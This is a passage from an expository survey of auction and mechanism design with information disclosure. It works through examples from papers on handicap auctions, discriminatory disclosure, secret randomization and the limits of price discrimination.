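No such guarantee exists if bidders already know their values. *Third-Party Data Providers Ruin Simple Mechanisms* (Cai, Echenique and colleagues, 2018) uses a distribution in which the value exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x, so every price above 1 earns the seller 1 on average. If the value is capped at 1,000, an informed buyer pays 1 on average, but an uninformed buyer would pay up to the mean, about 7.9. The gap grows without limit as the cap rises.

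### How hard the best design is to compute

When the signals are fixed, a computer can quickly find Myerson's auction. Cai and colleagues prove that finding the best auction and signals together is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One of those problems asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Cai and colleagues turn the list into an auction with one bidder per number, plus a bidder whose value for the item is always 1. Each of the other bidders has a value of 3, slightly more than 1, or 0, and the small probability that it is not 0 is proportional to that bidder's number. For each of these bidders, the seller can either reveal a value of 3 or pool it with the middle value, and this choice sorts the bidders into two groups. Cai and colleagues set the probabilities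 so that the two options earn almost the same from any one bidder. The remaining difference in revenue depends on the product of the two groups' sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, the possible products are 5, 8 and 9, and the largest comes from the equal split of 3 against 1 + 2. Because an equal split gives the largest product, finding the best auction shows whether one exists.

The seller can get close to the best revenue more easily. For any chosen error ε, Cai and colleagues' approximation scheme finds a design that earns at least 1 − ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in the number of bidders and values. Expected revenue equals the expected highest virtual value, so a bidder's signals matter only through the distribution of virtual values they produce. The algorithm rounds these distributions to a grid and lists the ones that partitions can produce for each bidder. It then goes through the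 bidders one at a time, tracking only the distribution of the highest virtual value so far.

The running time is still impractical. With an error of 10%, the bound on the number of rounded distributions is 10,000 times the number of bidders times the number of values, all raised to the 100th power.

Both proofs use the claim that random splitting is unnecessary. They therefore establish hardness only for a seller restricted to partitions, and an approximation only to the best partition. Extending these results to a seller who can split values at random requires a separate argument.

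### When the seller knows the item and bidders know their tastes

The bidders considered so far do not know their own values. In online advertising, advertisers often know what each kind of viewer is worth to them, but only the platform knows which kind is on the page. Daskalakis, Papadimitriou and Tzamos (2016), in *Does Information Revelation Improve Revenue?*, solve the joint problem for this case, allowing any number of rounds of signals and bids, and find that the best design sends no signals.

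Their proof treats one item of uncertain type as several separate items. Suppose the item is of type k with probability πₖ, and a bidder values that type at vₖ and wins it with probability xₖ. The bidder's expected value is the sum of πₖ·vₖ·xₖ over all types, the same as if each type were a separate good worth πₖ·vₖ that the bidder wins with probability xₖ. Hiding the type corresponds to selling the goods as a bundle, and revealing it corresponds to selling them separately. Neither is generally the best way to sell several goods.

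For example, suppose a viewer is equally likely to be a sports fan or a news reader, and one advertiser values each kind at 0, 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability. The platform earns at most 2/3 on average whether it reveals the kind and then sets a price or hides the kind and sets one price. Before revealing anything, it can instead let the advertiser either pay 1.5 for the viewer, whichever kind it is, or name one kind and pay 2 only if the viewer is of that kind.

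- An advertiser who values one kind at 2 and the other at 0 names the first kind and pays 1 on average.
- An advertiser with values of 2 and 1, or 2 and 2, pays 1.5 for either kind.
- All others decline.

Revenue is 2/9 × 1 + 3/9 × 1.5 = 13/18, or about 0.72. The platform doesn't need to look up the viewer's kind until the advertiser has chosen, so it can match ads to viewers without giving advertisers information that would earn them rent.

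With one bidder, the better of hiding the type and revealing it always earns at least a sixth of the optimum. The 2018 paper on data providers shows that this guarantee no longer holds if the bidder can also get a signal about the type from an outside firm. The shortfall can then grow with the logarithm of the number of types.

Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt (2026), in *Targeting Information in Ad Auction Mechanisms*, adapt the idea to auctions with several advertisers and ad slots. Each advertiser submits one bid per type of viewer, and the platform does not reveal which type each viewer is. Revenue rises as the platform learns more about viewers and falls as it discloses more to advertisers. In simulations using values estimated from bids on a large retailer's advertising platform, revenue is 68% higher than in the generalized second-price auction, the usual format for search ads, and advertisers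 are 29% better off.

Joint design also simplifies the sale of several products to one buyer who wants only one of them. Suppose a traveller is choosing between two hotels. One is worth 1 or 4 with equal probability, the other is worth nothing, and each hotel is equally likely to be the better one. If the traveller knows which hotel is better and what it is worth, a booking site that charges 4 sells half the time and earns 2 on average. If the site reveals only which hotel is better, it can charge 2.5 and always sell. Cai, Li and Wu (2025) prove in *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure* that a single price for all products, with suitable signals, earns at least half of the highest possible welfare, however the values are related. Two prices earn at least three-fifths. Hart and Nisan had shown that when the seller does not control information, no menu of limited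 size guarantees any fixed fraction of the best revenue. The single-price guarantee weakens gradually as the buyer learns more from other sources.

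## Bidders who report or pay before they finish learning

In the designs so far, information was free and bidders decided whether to take part after seeing their signals. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], the best of those designs raised 0.625. A seller who can charge bidders before they learn anything collects the full expected surplus of 2/3.

The seller charges each bidder an entry fee of 1/6 before letting them learn their values. This is what each bidder expects to gain from a second-price auction with no reserve price. The auction brings in 1/3 and the fees another 1/3. Because the seller collects all the surplus, it wants the surplus to be as large as possible and has no reason to hide anything from the bidders.

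The scheme fails if bidders can withdraw for a refund after learning their values. A bidder who pays the fee and then learns that their value is 0.3 expects to gain only 0.045 from the auction, and every bidder with a value below 0.577 would rather have the fee back. Without a refund, they stay in the auction because the fee is already spent.

### Honesty in two stages

A single fee cannot suit every bidder if bidders already know something about their values. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction* (Eső and Szentes, 2007) studies this case. Each bidder starts with a private type w, such as a rough estimate of the value. The seller can then let the bidder learn more, but does not see what the bidder learns. In the paper's used-car example, the buyer knows the model, age and mileage but not the colour, which the seller can reveal.

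Write z for the new information, called the shock, and v(w, z) for the resulting value. In the simplest case, v = w + z. The bidder first reports w, then learns z and reports that too. Let X(w, z) be the probability of winning after these two reports and T(w, z) the expected payment. Incentive compatibility now has two layers:

- Second report: a bidder who was honest about w must want to be honest about z. For every z and z′, v(w, z)·X(w, z) − T(w, z) ≥ v(w, z)·X(w, z′) − T(w, z′).
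- First report: honesty about w must yield at least as much, on average over z, as any false report w′ followed by whichever second report is then best.

The first-report condition must allow for a second lie because a bidder who has lied once usually wants to lie again. Suppose a bidder's value is the sum of type and shock, v = w + z, and a bidder with type 0.6 claims to have type 0.4. If the shock is 0.1, the bidder's value is 0.7. The best second report is then 0.3, because a bidder whose type really is 0.4 and whose shock is 0.3 also has a value of 0.7, faces the same options and does best by reporting honestly. Eső and Szentes prove in general that a liar corrects the first lie in this way, so that the two reports together give the true value.

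This correction is not always possible. If shocks never exceed 1, a bidder with type 0.9 who reported 0.4 cannot correct the lie after a shock of 0.8, because nobody with type 0.4 could have a value of 1.7. In *Discriminatory Information Disclosure*, Li and Shi (2017) therefore require an honest second report only from buyers whose first report was honest.

### A menu of options for one buyer

With a single buyer, the seller can do without the second report by offering a menu of options. An option is the right to buy the item later at a fixed strike price, in return for a fee now. The buyer picks an option, learns the value, and then decides whether to buy.

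Suppose w is uniform on [0,1], z is uniform on [−1,1], and the two are independent. The value can then be negative, in which case the buyer would not take the item even for free. The best menu of this kind gives type w a strike price of 1 − w for a fee of w²/2.

1. For a buyer of type w, an option with strike price p is worth (1 + w − p)²/4 before the shock, as long as p is between w − 1 and w + 1.
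2. If the buyer picks the option meant for type w′, the strike price is 1 − w′, and the net gain is (w + w′)²/4 − w′²/2.
3. This is largest at w′ = w, where it equals w²/2. Honest choice is therefore best, and every type is willing to take part.

For instance, a buyer of type 0.6 pays 0.18 for an option with a strike price of 0.4 and gains 0.18 on average. If the same buyer chose the option meant for type 0.4, which costs 0.08 and has a strike price of 0.6, the average gain would be only 0.17.

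| One buyer, w uniform on [0,1], z uniform on [−1,1] | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Buyer learns nothing more, price 1/2 | 0.250 |
| Buyer learns the value for free, price 3/4 | 0.281 |
| One fee of 4/9, then the buyer learns the value and may take the item for free | 0.296 |
| Menu of options | 0.333 |
| Seller observes the shock itself | 0.333 |

Buyers with high types pay more up front for a low strike price, because they expect to use the option often. Buyers can still lose money. A buyer of type 0.5 pays 0.125 for the option and uses it only half the time.

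### Why the seller does as well as if it saw the shock

The last two rows of the table are equal, and Eső and Szentes show that this is no accident. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Isolate the part of the seller's information that is new to the bidder. If the seller can reveal the value itself, take the percentile of that value among all the values a bidder of type w might have. This percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever w is, so it is independent of what the bidder already knew. It serves as the shock.
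2. Imagine a seller that commits to its rules and then observes every bidder's shock. Only the types are private, so Myerson's allocation rule applies, with an adjusted virtual value, φ(w, z) = v(w, z) − v₁(w, z)·(1 − F(w))/f(w). Here F and f describe the distribution of types, and v₁ is the rate at which the value rises with the type when the shock is fixed.
3. This imaginary seller could always ignore the shocks, so the real seller cannot earn more by releasing them, in full or blurred.
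4. Now let the bidders observe the shocks and report them. In any mechanism that satisfies both layers of honesty, a bidder's expected gain rises with the type at the rate E[v₁(w, z)·X(w, z)]. The imaginary seller must leave bidders exactly the same rent for the same allocation.
5. The real seller therefore earns the same revenue if it can get bidders to report honestly under the allocation rule in step 2. For this to work, the rule must favour higher types: of two bidders with the same final value, the one who started with the higher type must win at least as often.

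In the one-buyer example, v₁ is 1 and the buyer buys with probability w, so the buyer's rent is the area under that probability from 0 to w, which is w²/2. The buyer earns no rent from the shock, because the buyer did not know it when choosing an option and the fee already includes the average gain from learning it.

Eső and Szentes assume that bidders are risk neutral, that their information is independent of one another's, that a higher type makes higher values more likely, and that (1 − F)/f does not rise with the type. They also assume that the effect of the type on the value does not grow with the shock, and that, among combinations of type and shock that give the same final value, this effect does not grow with the type. These last two conditions hold when v = w + z.

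These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The real seller can earn as much as the imaginary seller in an example that Eső and Szentes present as a case where the real seller earns less. In it, w is uniform on [0,1] and the value is uniform between 0 and w. The adjusted virtual value is z(2w − 1), so the imaginary seller sells to every type above 1/2 and earns 1/8. The real seller can also earn 1/8 by offering the item for 1/4 before the buyer learns anything more. Types above 1/2 accept because they expect the value to be w/2, which is more than 1/4.

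The seller does fall short of the imaginary seller when there are only a few possible types. Li and Shi cite a 2015 result by Krähmer and Strausz that shows this for two types. A high type who pretends to be low can also misreport the shock, and so buys in cases where a seller who saw the shock would refuse to sell. The shortfall disappears as the types get closer together.

### The handicap auction

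With several bidders, the seller can replace the options with a handicap auction if v₁ is constant. In the first round, each bidder privately buys a price premium from a menu, and smaller premiums cost more. The seller then lets the bidders learn their values. The second round is a second-price auction with no reserve, and the winner pays the second-highest bid plus their own premium. Each bidder's dominant strategy in this round is to bid their value minus their premium.

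If types and shocks are distributed as in the one-buyer example, type w buys a premium of 1 − w. Suppose Ann has type 0.8 and Bob has type 0.5, so their premiums are 0.2 and 0.5. Ann then learns that her value is 0.9 and bids 0.7. Bob learns that his value is 1.1 and bids 0.6. Ann wins and pays 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, although Bob values the item more.

The seller accepts this inefficiency to charge high types more. If Bob's low type did not put him at a disadvantage, Ann would have less reason to pay for a small premium. In the symmetric version of Myerson's auction, by contrast, the seller sometimes keeps the item but never sells it to a bidder who values it less than another bidder does.

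Competition reduces what bidders will pay in the first round, because they expect to gain less in the second. In this example, a premium of zero costs 0.5 with one bidder and 0.375 with two. Expected revenue still rises from 0.333 to 0.567.

The contrast with the earlier advice to pool high values comes from timing. A seller gives up rent on whatever it tells bidders if it must inform them before they do anything, but not if it sells the options or premiums first.

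### Different information for different types

Eső and Szentes concluded that the seller should reveal everything it can. Li and Shi show that this is true only if the seller's signals are about the shock, and that a signal about the value itself can earn the seller more.

In the one-buyer example, suppose the seller has a test that shows only whether the value exceeds 1/4. The seller offers the test for free and then charges 5/8 for the item.

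- A buyer of type w who gets good news knows that the value is between 1/4 and 1 + w, and estimates it at 5/8 + w/2. Every type therefore buys.
- A buyer who gets bad news knows that the value is below 1/4 and does not buy.
- The news is good with probability (3/4 + w)/2, which averages 5/8 over all types. Revenue is 5/8 × 5/8, or about 0.391.

This is more than the 0.333 that a seller could earn by observing the shock. This is possible because the test uses information that the imaginary seller lacks. Telling a buyer whether v exceeds 1/4 is the same as telling them whether z exceeds 1/4 − w, so the cutoff for the shock depends on the buyer's true type. A seller who can only release the shock would have to ask the buyer for their type to set this cutoff, and the buyer could lie.

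Which result applies therefore depends on what the seller's test measures. Showing the buyer a car's colour reveals only the shock if the buyer's taste in colours is unrelated to what they already know. A test drive that tells the buyer only whether they prefer the car to a standard model is a signal about the whole value. Li and Shi call signals about the value direct disclosure and signals about the shock orthogonal disclosure. They consider orthogonal disclosure impractical when the seller's information is correlated with the buyer's, because the test would first have to remove what the buyer already knows.

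In one example, a direct signal eliminates the buyer's rent entirely. The item is worth 1/2 to the seller. The buyer's type θ is uniform between 1/2 and 1, and the buyer's value is uniform between 1 − 1/θ and 1. The seller tells the buyer only whether the value exceeds 1/2 and charges a price of 3/4. Higher types are more likely to have a value above 1/2, but every type that learns its value is above 1/2 expects it to be 3/4 on average. Trade therefore occurs exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and the seller gains the whole surplus, 3/32 on average. The best menu of options with full disclosure gains the seller only 7/96, about 78% as much.

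The general argument covers a single risk-neutral buyer and starts from any menu of options with full disclosure. Suppose a low type's value exceeds its strike price p with probability 0.4, and a high type's value exceeds p with probability 0.7.

1. The seller tells a buyer who picks the low type's option only whether the value exceeds p. An honest low type buys in the same cases as before.
2. The seller raises that option's strike price by 0.1 and cuts its fee by 0.04. The low type pays the extra 0.1 in 40% of cases, so they come out even. They still buy after good news if the increase is small enough, because their estimate is then well above p. Under full disclosure, buyers with values just above p would have dropped out.
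3. A high type who picks this option pays the extra 0.1 in 70% of cases, which costs 0.07, and saves only 0.04. Pretending to be a low type is now worth 0.03 less, so the seller can raise the high type's own fee by 0.03.

Trade occurs in the same cases as before, so the whole gain comes from reducing the high type's rent. With finitely many types, the proof requires that a higher type make higher values more likely, that the lowest type sometimes buy, and that the next type be strictly more likely than the lowest to have a value above the lowest type's strike price. With a continuum of types, Li and Shi use a stronger ordering, under which a higher type also has a higher expected value conditional on the value exceeding any given level.

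They do not find the best policy. Guo, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure*, find it for two types, under some regularity conditions. The high type learns only whether the value exceeds the seller's cost, and the low type learns only whether it lies in some interval above that cost. This interval may leave out the highest values. A high type is most likely, relative to a low type, to have those values, so leaving them out makes the low type's contract less attractive to a high type. Guo and colleagues conclude that the seller generally has to give the two types different information.

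### Keeping the information structure secret

In all these designs, buyers know how the seller produces their signals. The seller can instead announce a lottery over several information structures and keep the outcome secret. The buyer then sees a signal without knowing what it means, and the seller can decode it once the buyer reports it.

*Information disclosure and full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (Krähmer 2020) introduced this method for extracting surplus. *Perfect Robust Implementation by Private Information Design* (Ivanov 2023) explains that each information structure has its own set of signals, which can let the seller detect a false report. For example, suppose a buyer's value is either 1 or 3. The seller secretly draws a random code number for each value, and the buyer sees the number for the true one. A buyer who sees 0.82 can't tell whether it stands for 1 or 3. If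 the buyer reports 0.82, the seller can charge exactly the buyer's value. If the buyer reports any other number, it will almost certainly match neither code, and the seller can then refuse to sell or impose a penalty.

According to Ivanov, Krähmer shows that the seller can extract the full surplus from a buyer who starts with no private information, has finitely many possible values and cares only about the average gain. Ivanov's own construction covers a continuous range of values and needs only two information structures. Suppose the value v is uniform on [0,1]. The seller secretly tosses a coin, and the signal is v after heads and 1 − v after tails.

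A buyer who sees 0.3 knows that the value is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If the buyer reports 0.3, the seller decodes it and charges exactly the value. If the buyer reports 0.1, the price is 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, which is still 0.5 on average. The buyer is then equally likely to gain or lose 0.2. A risk-neutral buyer therefore gains nothing on average from lying, and a risk-averse buyer strictly prefers to be honest.

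Ivanov compares this to a staff survey that a manager has to pass on to the company's leaders. If only the leaders know whether a score of 100 means excellent or terrible, the manager does not know which way to falsify the results.

For a risk-neutral buyer who knows nothing at first, much simpler schemes also extract everything. The seller could tell this buyer nothing and charge 1/2. Secret randomization adds three things:

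- An honest buyer never pays more than the item is worth to them.
- The seller learns the value, which matters if its own cost depends on it.
- The scheme still works if the buyer is risk averse, whereas hiding information from a risk-averse buyer lowers what they will pay.

However, the buyer must be bound by the report before seeing the price. Otherwise, a buyer who sees 0.3 can report 0.1, buy if the price is 0.1 and refuse if it is 0.9, for an average gain of 0.1.

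Ivanov's buyer may also start with private information, but only information that does not affect how much they would pay, such as their degree of risk aversion. Ivanov notes Krähmer's observation that full extraction is generally impossible if a risk-neutral buyer's initial information affects the value and is independent of what the seller can reveal. The one-buyer example with v = w + z is such a case. If the seller's signals are about z alone, the seller can learn at most z from a secret code, and a seller that observes z earns 0.333 out of a possible 0.583.

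This is also why secret randomization does not contradict Eső and Szentes. Their bound is the revenue of a seller that observes the new information, and a secret code is another way for the seller to observe it. When the buyer has no initial information, the bound equals the whole surplus, which the entry fee also collects.

### When bidders also choose what to learn

The schemes above assume that bidders learn whatever the seller allows them to. If learning takes effort that the seller cannot see, bidders must also find the effort worthwhile.

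Suppose that, in the entry-fee scheme, learning one's value costs k. A bidder who doesn't learn it bids 1/2 and gains 1/8 from the auction on average, compared with 1/6 for a bidder who does. Both therefore learn only if k is at most 1/24. The seller has to lower each fee to 1/6 − k, which reduces total revenue to 2/3 − 2k.

The problem is harder when bidders start with private information, as the one-buyer menu shows. Suppose that learning the value costs 0.01. A buyer of type 0.95 has a strike price of 0.05 and will almost certainly want the item, so learning is worth only 0.0025 to them and they buy without it. If the same buyer picked the option for type 0.5, with a strike price of 0.5, learning would be worth 0.076, so they would learn. Because a buyer's report can change whether they learn, the seller cannot check the incentives for honest reporting and for learning separately.

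Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, gives general conditions for such problems, with any number of periods. In each period, bidders report, the mechanism recommends actions, and bidders privately choose what to do. Their actions affect both their payoffs and what they learn next. Tian calls a mechanism jointly incentive compatible if honest reports and obedience form an equilibrium at every stage. Under regularity conditions, this is equivalent to two requirements, provided that beliefs are consistent:

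- Choice obedience: after any report, the recommended action is best for the bidder, given that they will be honest and obedient from then on.
- Honest reporting of histories: an honest report yields at least as much as any false report followed by the best hidden actions.

Honest reporting thus takes into account the same double deviations as in a static auction, but over the whole future. Choice obedience is more demanding than its static counterpart because it also applies after false reports, so the recommended action must be optimal even for a bidder who has just lied.

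Bidders also have to report more in Tian's model than in Eső and Szentes's, where a bidder reports a type and then a shock. Tian's bidders report their entire private history, including past signals and hidden actions, because two bidders with the same current estimate may have checked with different care and expect to learn different things later. Reporting only current types is enough if, for every plan of reports and actions, some plan of misreporting only current types leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

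Even replacing an arbitrary mechanism with a direct one requires the extra assumption that both give the same probabilities for everything that follows a given history, including histories in which somebody has deviated. Matching the recommended outcomes is not enough, since hidden actions could differ and produce different information.

Disclosure also changes how much bidders gain by learning for themselves. Tian shows that a seller who chooses the best disclosure one period at a time need not end up with the best overall plan. In Tian's application to auctions with interdependent values, the first-price auction raises more revenue than the second-price auction under the equilibria considered. Milgrom and Weber had found the opposite ranking for bidders whose information is fixed.

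## A mediator that informs the auctioneer about bidders

In the designs so far, the mediator's signals went to the bidders. In many markets, though, the bidders already know what the item is worth to them and the seller does not. An ad exchange, for example, can use its data to predict what each advertiser would pay, while the publishers who own the ad slots set the prices. The exchange then decides how much to tell the publishers about the advertisers.

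### The seller has to be willing to obey

Sending signals to the seller moves the obedience constraint to the seller's side. Take a single buyer. The seller's best selling rule is a take-it-or-leave-it price, and the buyer accepts any price up to their value. The seller has not committed to a price in advance, so after each signal it charges whatever price earns the most from the buyers who could have produced that signal. Economists call this group of buyers a segment. If S(p) is the share of the segment with a value of at least p, the seller is willing to charge p only if

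p·S(p) ≥ p′·S(p′) for every other price p′.

Signals cannot lower the seller's average revenue, because the seller could always ignore them and charge the price it would have charged anyway.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out everything a mediator can achieve under this constraint. Suppose the buyer's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and the item costs the seller nothing. Without signals, the seller charges 2 and sells two-thirds of the time, earning 4/3 on average, while a price of 1 or 3 would earn only 1. Only a buyer with value 3 gains anything, so buyer surplus averages 1/3, and a buyer with value 1 doesn't get the item, even though it costs nothing to provide.

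A mediator that knows the value can send one of three signals:

| Values in the segment | Weight | Share worth 1 | Share worth 2 | Share worth 3 | Lowest value, charged as the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 2 only | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the top segment, prices of 1, 2 and 3 all earn 1, so the seller is willing to charge 1. In the middle segment, prices of 2 and 3 both earn 2. If the seller charges the lowest value in each segment, it always sells. Its revenue is 2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 = 4/3, the same as before, and buyer surplus rises to 2/3.

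The segments come from a simple procedure.

1. Find the mix of all three values that makes the seller indifferent between them as prices. Half the buyers must be worth at least 2 and a third must be worth 3, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.
2. Take as many buyers as possible out of the market in this mix. Buyers worth 1 run out when the segment has a weight of 2/3.
3. Removing the segment lowers the revenue from each of the three prices by the same amount, so 2 is still the best price for the buyers who remain.
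4. Repeat with the values that are left until nobody remains.

A price of 2 is optimal in every segment, so the seller earns what it would earn by charging 2 to everyone. The same construction works for any distribution of values. These segments can also give buyers their worst outcome, because the seller is equally willing to charge the highest value in each one.

| One buyer worth 1, 2 or 3 | Revenue | Buyer surplus | Welfare |
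|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, price 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Three segments, lowest value charged | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Three segments, highest value charged | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Seller learns the value | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A mediator can mix the last three outcomes to produce any combination of buyer surplus and revenue in which surplus is not negative, revenue is at least 4/3 and the two add up to at most 2. No other combination is possible, so requiring the seller's obedience rules out only combinations with revenue below 4/3.

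The buyers' best outcome depends only slightly on the seller breaking ties in their favour. Suppose the mediator takes a tenth of the first segment's buyers who value the good at 2 or 3 and combines them with everyone else in a second segment. The seller then strictly prefers to charge 1 in the first segment and 2 in the second, and buyer surplus falls only from 0.667 to 0.633.

Bergemann and colleagues also claimed that the mediator never needs the seller to randomize between prices. Kuwahara gives counterexamples in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026). For example, if the buyer's value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, prices of 1 and 2 both earn the seller 1 on average. A seller who tosses a coin between them leaves the buyer with an average surplus of 1/4. To get the same result with fixed prices, the mediator would need two segments with the same mix of buyers and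 different prices, but the 2015 definition treats segments with the same mix as one. The main theorem still holds because its proof allows random prices, and Kuwahara shows that fixed prices can achieve almost all the same combinations.

A regulator who writes one disclosure rule for many markets may know which values are possible but not how common they are. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (Tekdir 2026) finds the limits that hold across all distributions of values. With values of 1, 2 and 3 and revenue of 4/3, buyers could get as much as 7/9 in some market, compared with 2/3 when the values are equally likely. Across all levels of revenue, the most buyers can get is 5/6. They get this without any signals when the whole market has the same mix of values as the top segment in the example and the seller charges 1.

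### Why buyers would mislead the mediator

All of this assumes that the mediator already knows the buyer's value. If it had to ask, buyers worth 2 or 3 would gain more by claiming to be worth 1, because they would then always pay 1. A buyer worth 3 who answers honestly lands in the top segment with probability 2/3 and pays 1, and otherwise pays 2, for an average gain of 5/3. Lying raises that gain to 2. For a buyer worth 2, lying raises the average gain from 1/3 to 1. If everyone claims to be worth 1, the seller learns nothing from the signal, and the price goes back to 2.

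Bergemann and Morris make this point about the buyer-optimal segments in general. These segments are best for buyers as a group, but individual buyers would want to understate their values. In the working paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) explain that this happens because buyers with the same value must sometimes face different prices. They add that buyers who expect a data company to use their information this way would have a reason to hide it beforehand, even if the company is trying to help them.

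In the three-value example, a mediator that must ask buyers for their values cannot help them under any scheme. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that a buyer who reports a value of i faces a price of 1 and a price of 2, respectively, for i = 1, 2, 3.

1. A buyer worth 2 gains only when the price is 1, so honesty requires a₂ ≥ a₁. The seller charges 1 instead of 2 only if at least half the buyers in the segment are worth 1, so a₁ ≥ a₂ + a₃. Both can hold only if a₁ = a₂ and a₃ = 0.
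2. A buyer worth 3 gains 2 at a price of 1 and 1 at a price of 2. Since a₃ is 0, honesty requires b₃ ≥ 2a₂ + b₂.
3. The seller charges 3 instead of 2 only if the segment has at least twice as many buyers worth 3 as buyers worth 2, so 1 − b₃ ≥ 2(1 − a₂ − b₂).
4. Adding the inequalities in steps 2 and 3 gives b₂ ≥ 1. Buyers worth 2 therefore always face a price of 2, and by step 2 so do buyers worth 3.

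The outcome is the same as with no mediator.

A mediator can infer values from data instead of asking bidders for them, but its inferences will be imperfect. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019) studies a mediator that sees only a noisy signal of the buyer's value. A mediator that knows values exactly can give buyers their best outcome using only segments in which the original price remains optimal, so prices never need to rise. When the mediator's knowledge is noisy, restricting it to such segments can reduce welfare.

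### Buyers who choose what to disclose

Buyers may be able to prove facts about themselves, which rules out the lie in the previous example. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019), the buyer decides what verifiable evidence to show, and the seller then sets a price without any prior commitment. The seller draws conclusions from silence as well as from evidence.

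If a buyer can only reveal everything or nothing, disclosure never helps buyers who face a single seller. Suppose the seller charges p to buyers who say nothing. Every buyer who values the good above p stays silent, because the seller charges buyers who reveal their value exactly that value. If p were lower than the price without disclosure, the seller could charge silent buyers that higher price and earn as much as it did from the whole market, while charging p would earn no more than it did before. The seller would therefore return to the higher price. Disclosure can also leave buyers worse off. If the seller assumes that silent buyers have the highest possible value, nobody gains by staying silent, and the seller collects the entire surplus.

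Partial evidence works better. Suppose the value is uniform on [0,1] and the buyer can prove that it lies in a given interval. A seller who knows only that the value is between 1/2 and 1 charges 1/2, and one who knows that it is between 1/4 and 1/2 charges 1/4. Buyers can therefore sort themselves into intervals, each half as long as the one above it, and everyone buys at the lowest value in their interval. A buyer with value 0.8 cannot prove that their value is in a lower interval, and more precise evidence does not help them if the seller responds to unexpected evidence by assuming the highest value consistent with it.

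| One buyer, value uniform on [0,1] | Revenue | Buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, price 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| All-or-nothing evidence, everyone reveals | 1/2 | 0 |
| Evidence that the value lies in a halving interval | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Buyers' best outcome with a mediator that knows the value | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Buyers with values above 1/2 pay what they would have paid anyway, and the others are now offered prices they are willing to pay. The seller gains too, so buyers who control their own evidence capture less than a mediator could capture for them. Ali and colleagues also find that all-or-nothing evidence is enough to help buyers when sellers compete. A buyer who is nearly indifferent between two products can prove it and get both sellers to cut their prices, while a buyer with a strong preference stays silent. Both kinds of market have several equilibria, so buyers need to coordinate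 on what to reveal.

### Several bidders

With several bidders, the seller responds to a signal by choosing an auction instead of a price. *The Limits of an Information Intermediary in Auction Design* (Alijani, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) assumes that bidders' values are independent and that the mediator knows them all. The mediator sends one public signal, and the seller then runs whichever auction earns the most given that signal. The auction must still make honesty worthwhile for bidders, but the mediator does not control it.

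The seller can ignore the signal here too, so bidders can get at most the highest possible welfare minus the revenue from Myerson's auction without signals. Alijani and colleagues use this bound as their benchmark. A single buyer can always reach it, but two bidders with two possible values each sometimes cannot.

One difficulty is that a public signal can correlate the bidders' values. If the mediator announces that exactly one bidder has a high value, each bidder can infer the other's value from their own, and the seller can use side-bets like those of Cremer and McLean to take the whole surplus. With two bidders and two possible values each, any correlation lets the seller do this, so only signals that keep the values independent can give the bidders any surplus.

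Such signals can still backfire. Suppose bidder 1 is worth 4 or 2 with equal probability, and bidder 2 is worth just under 2 with probability 0.9 and 1.8 otherwise. Without signals, the seller does this:

- If bidder 2 reports 1.8, it sells to bidder 1 at a price of 2.
- Otherwise, it offers the item to bidder 1 at 4 and, if bidder 1 refuses, to bidder 2 at just under 2.

Revenue is 2.9. Bidder 1 gains 2 when bidder 1's value is 4 and bidder 2's value is 1.8, which happens 5% of the time, so bidder surplus is 0.1.

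The seller could also charge bidder 1 a price of 4 when bidder 2 reports 1.8, and sell to bidder 2 at 1.8 if bidder 1 refuses. This would add 0.09 to average revenue. But when bidder 2's value is almost 2, bidder 2 could then claim it is 1.8, so the seller would have to offer the lower price in that case too, which costs 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. The gain and the loss cancel, and a tiny change in the probabilities makes the seller prefer to charge bidder 1 only 2.

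Bidder 1 always has the higher value, so the auction is inefficient only when it sells to bidder 2. This happens only when bidder 1's value is 2 and bidder 2's is just under 2, so the welfare loss is negligible. Now suppose the mediator insists on eliminating this loss.

1. As long as bidder 2 might be worth almost 2, the seller has almost nothing to lose by charging bidder 1 a price of 4. To get bidder 1 a price of 2, the mediator has to tell the seller that bidder 2 is worth 1.8.
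2. The seller then no longer needs to keep bidder 2 honest, so it can fall back on bidder 2 at 1.8 for free. If bidder 1 is worth 4 with probability q, charging 4 first earns 1.8 + 2.2q, and charging 2 earns 2. The seller charges 2 only if q is at most 1/11.
3. The mediator can therefore include at most one bidder worth 4 for every ten worth 2. The values 2 and 1.8 occur together 5% of the time, so a bidder worth 4 gets the low price at most 0.5% of the time.

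Bidder surplus is then about 0.01, a tenth of what bidders would have without a mediator. If bidder 2's lower value is closer to 2, bidders keep an even smaller fraction, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

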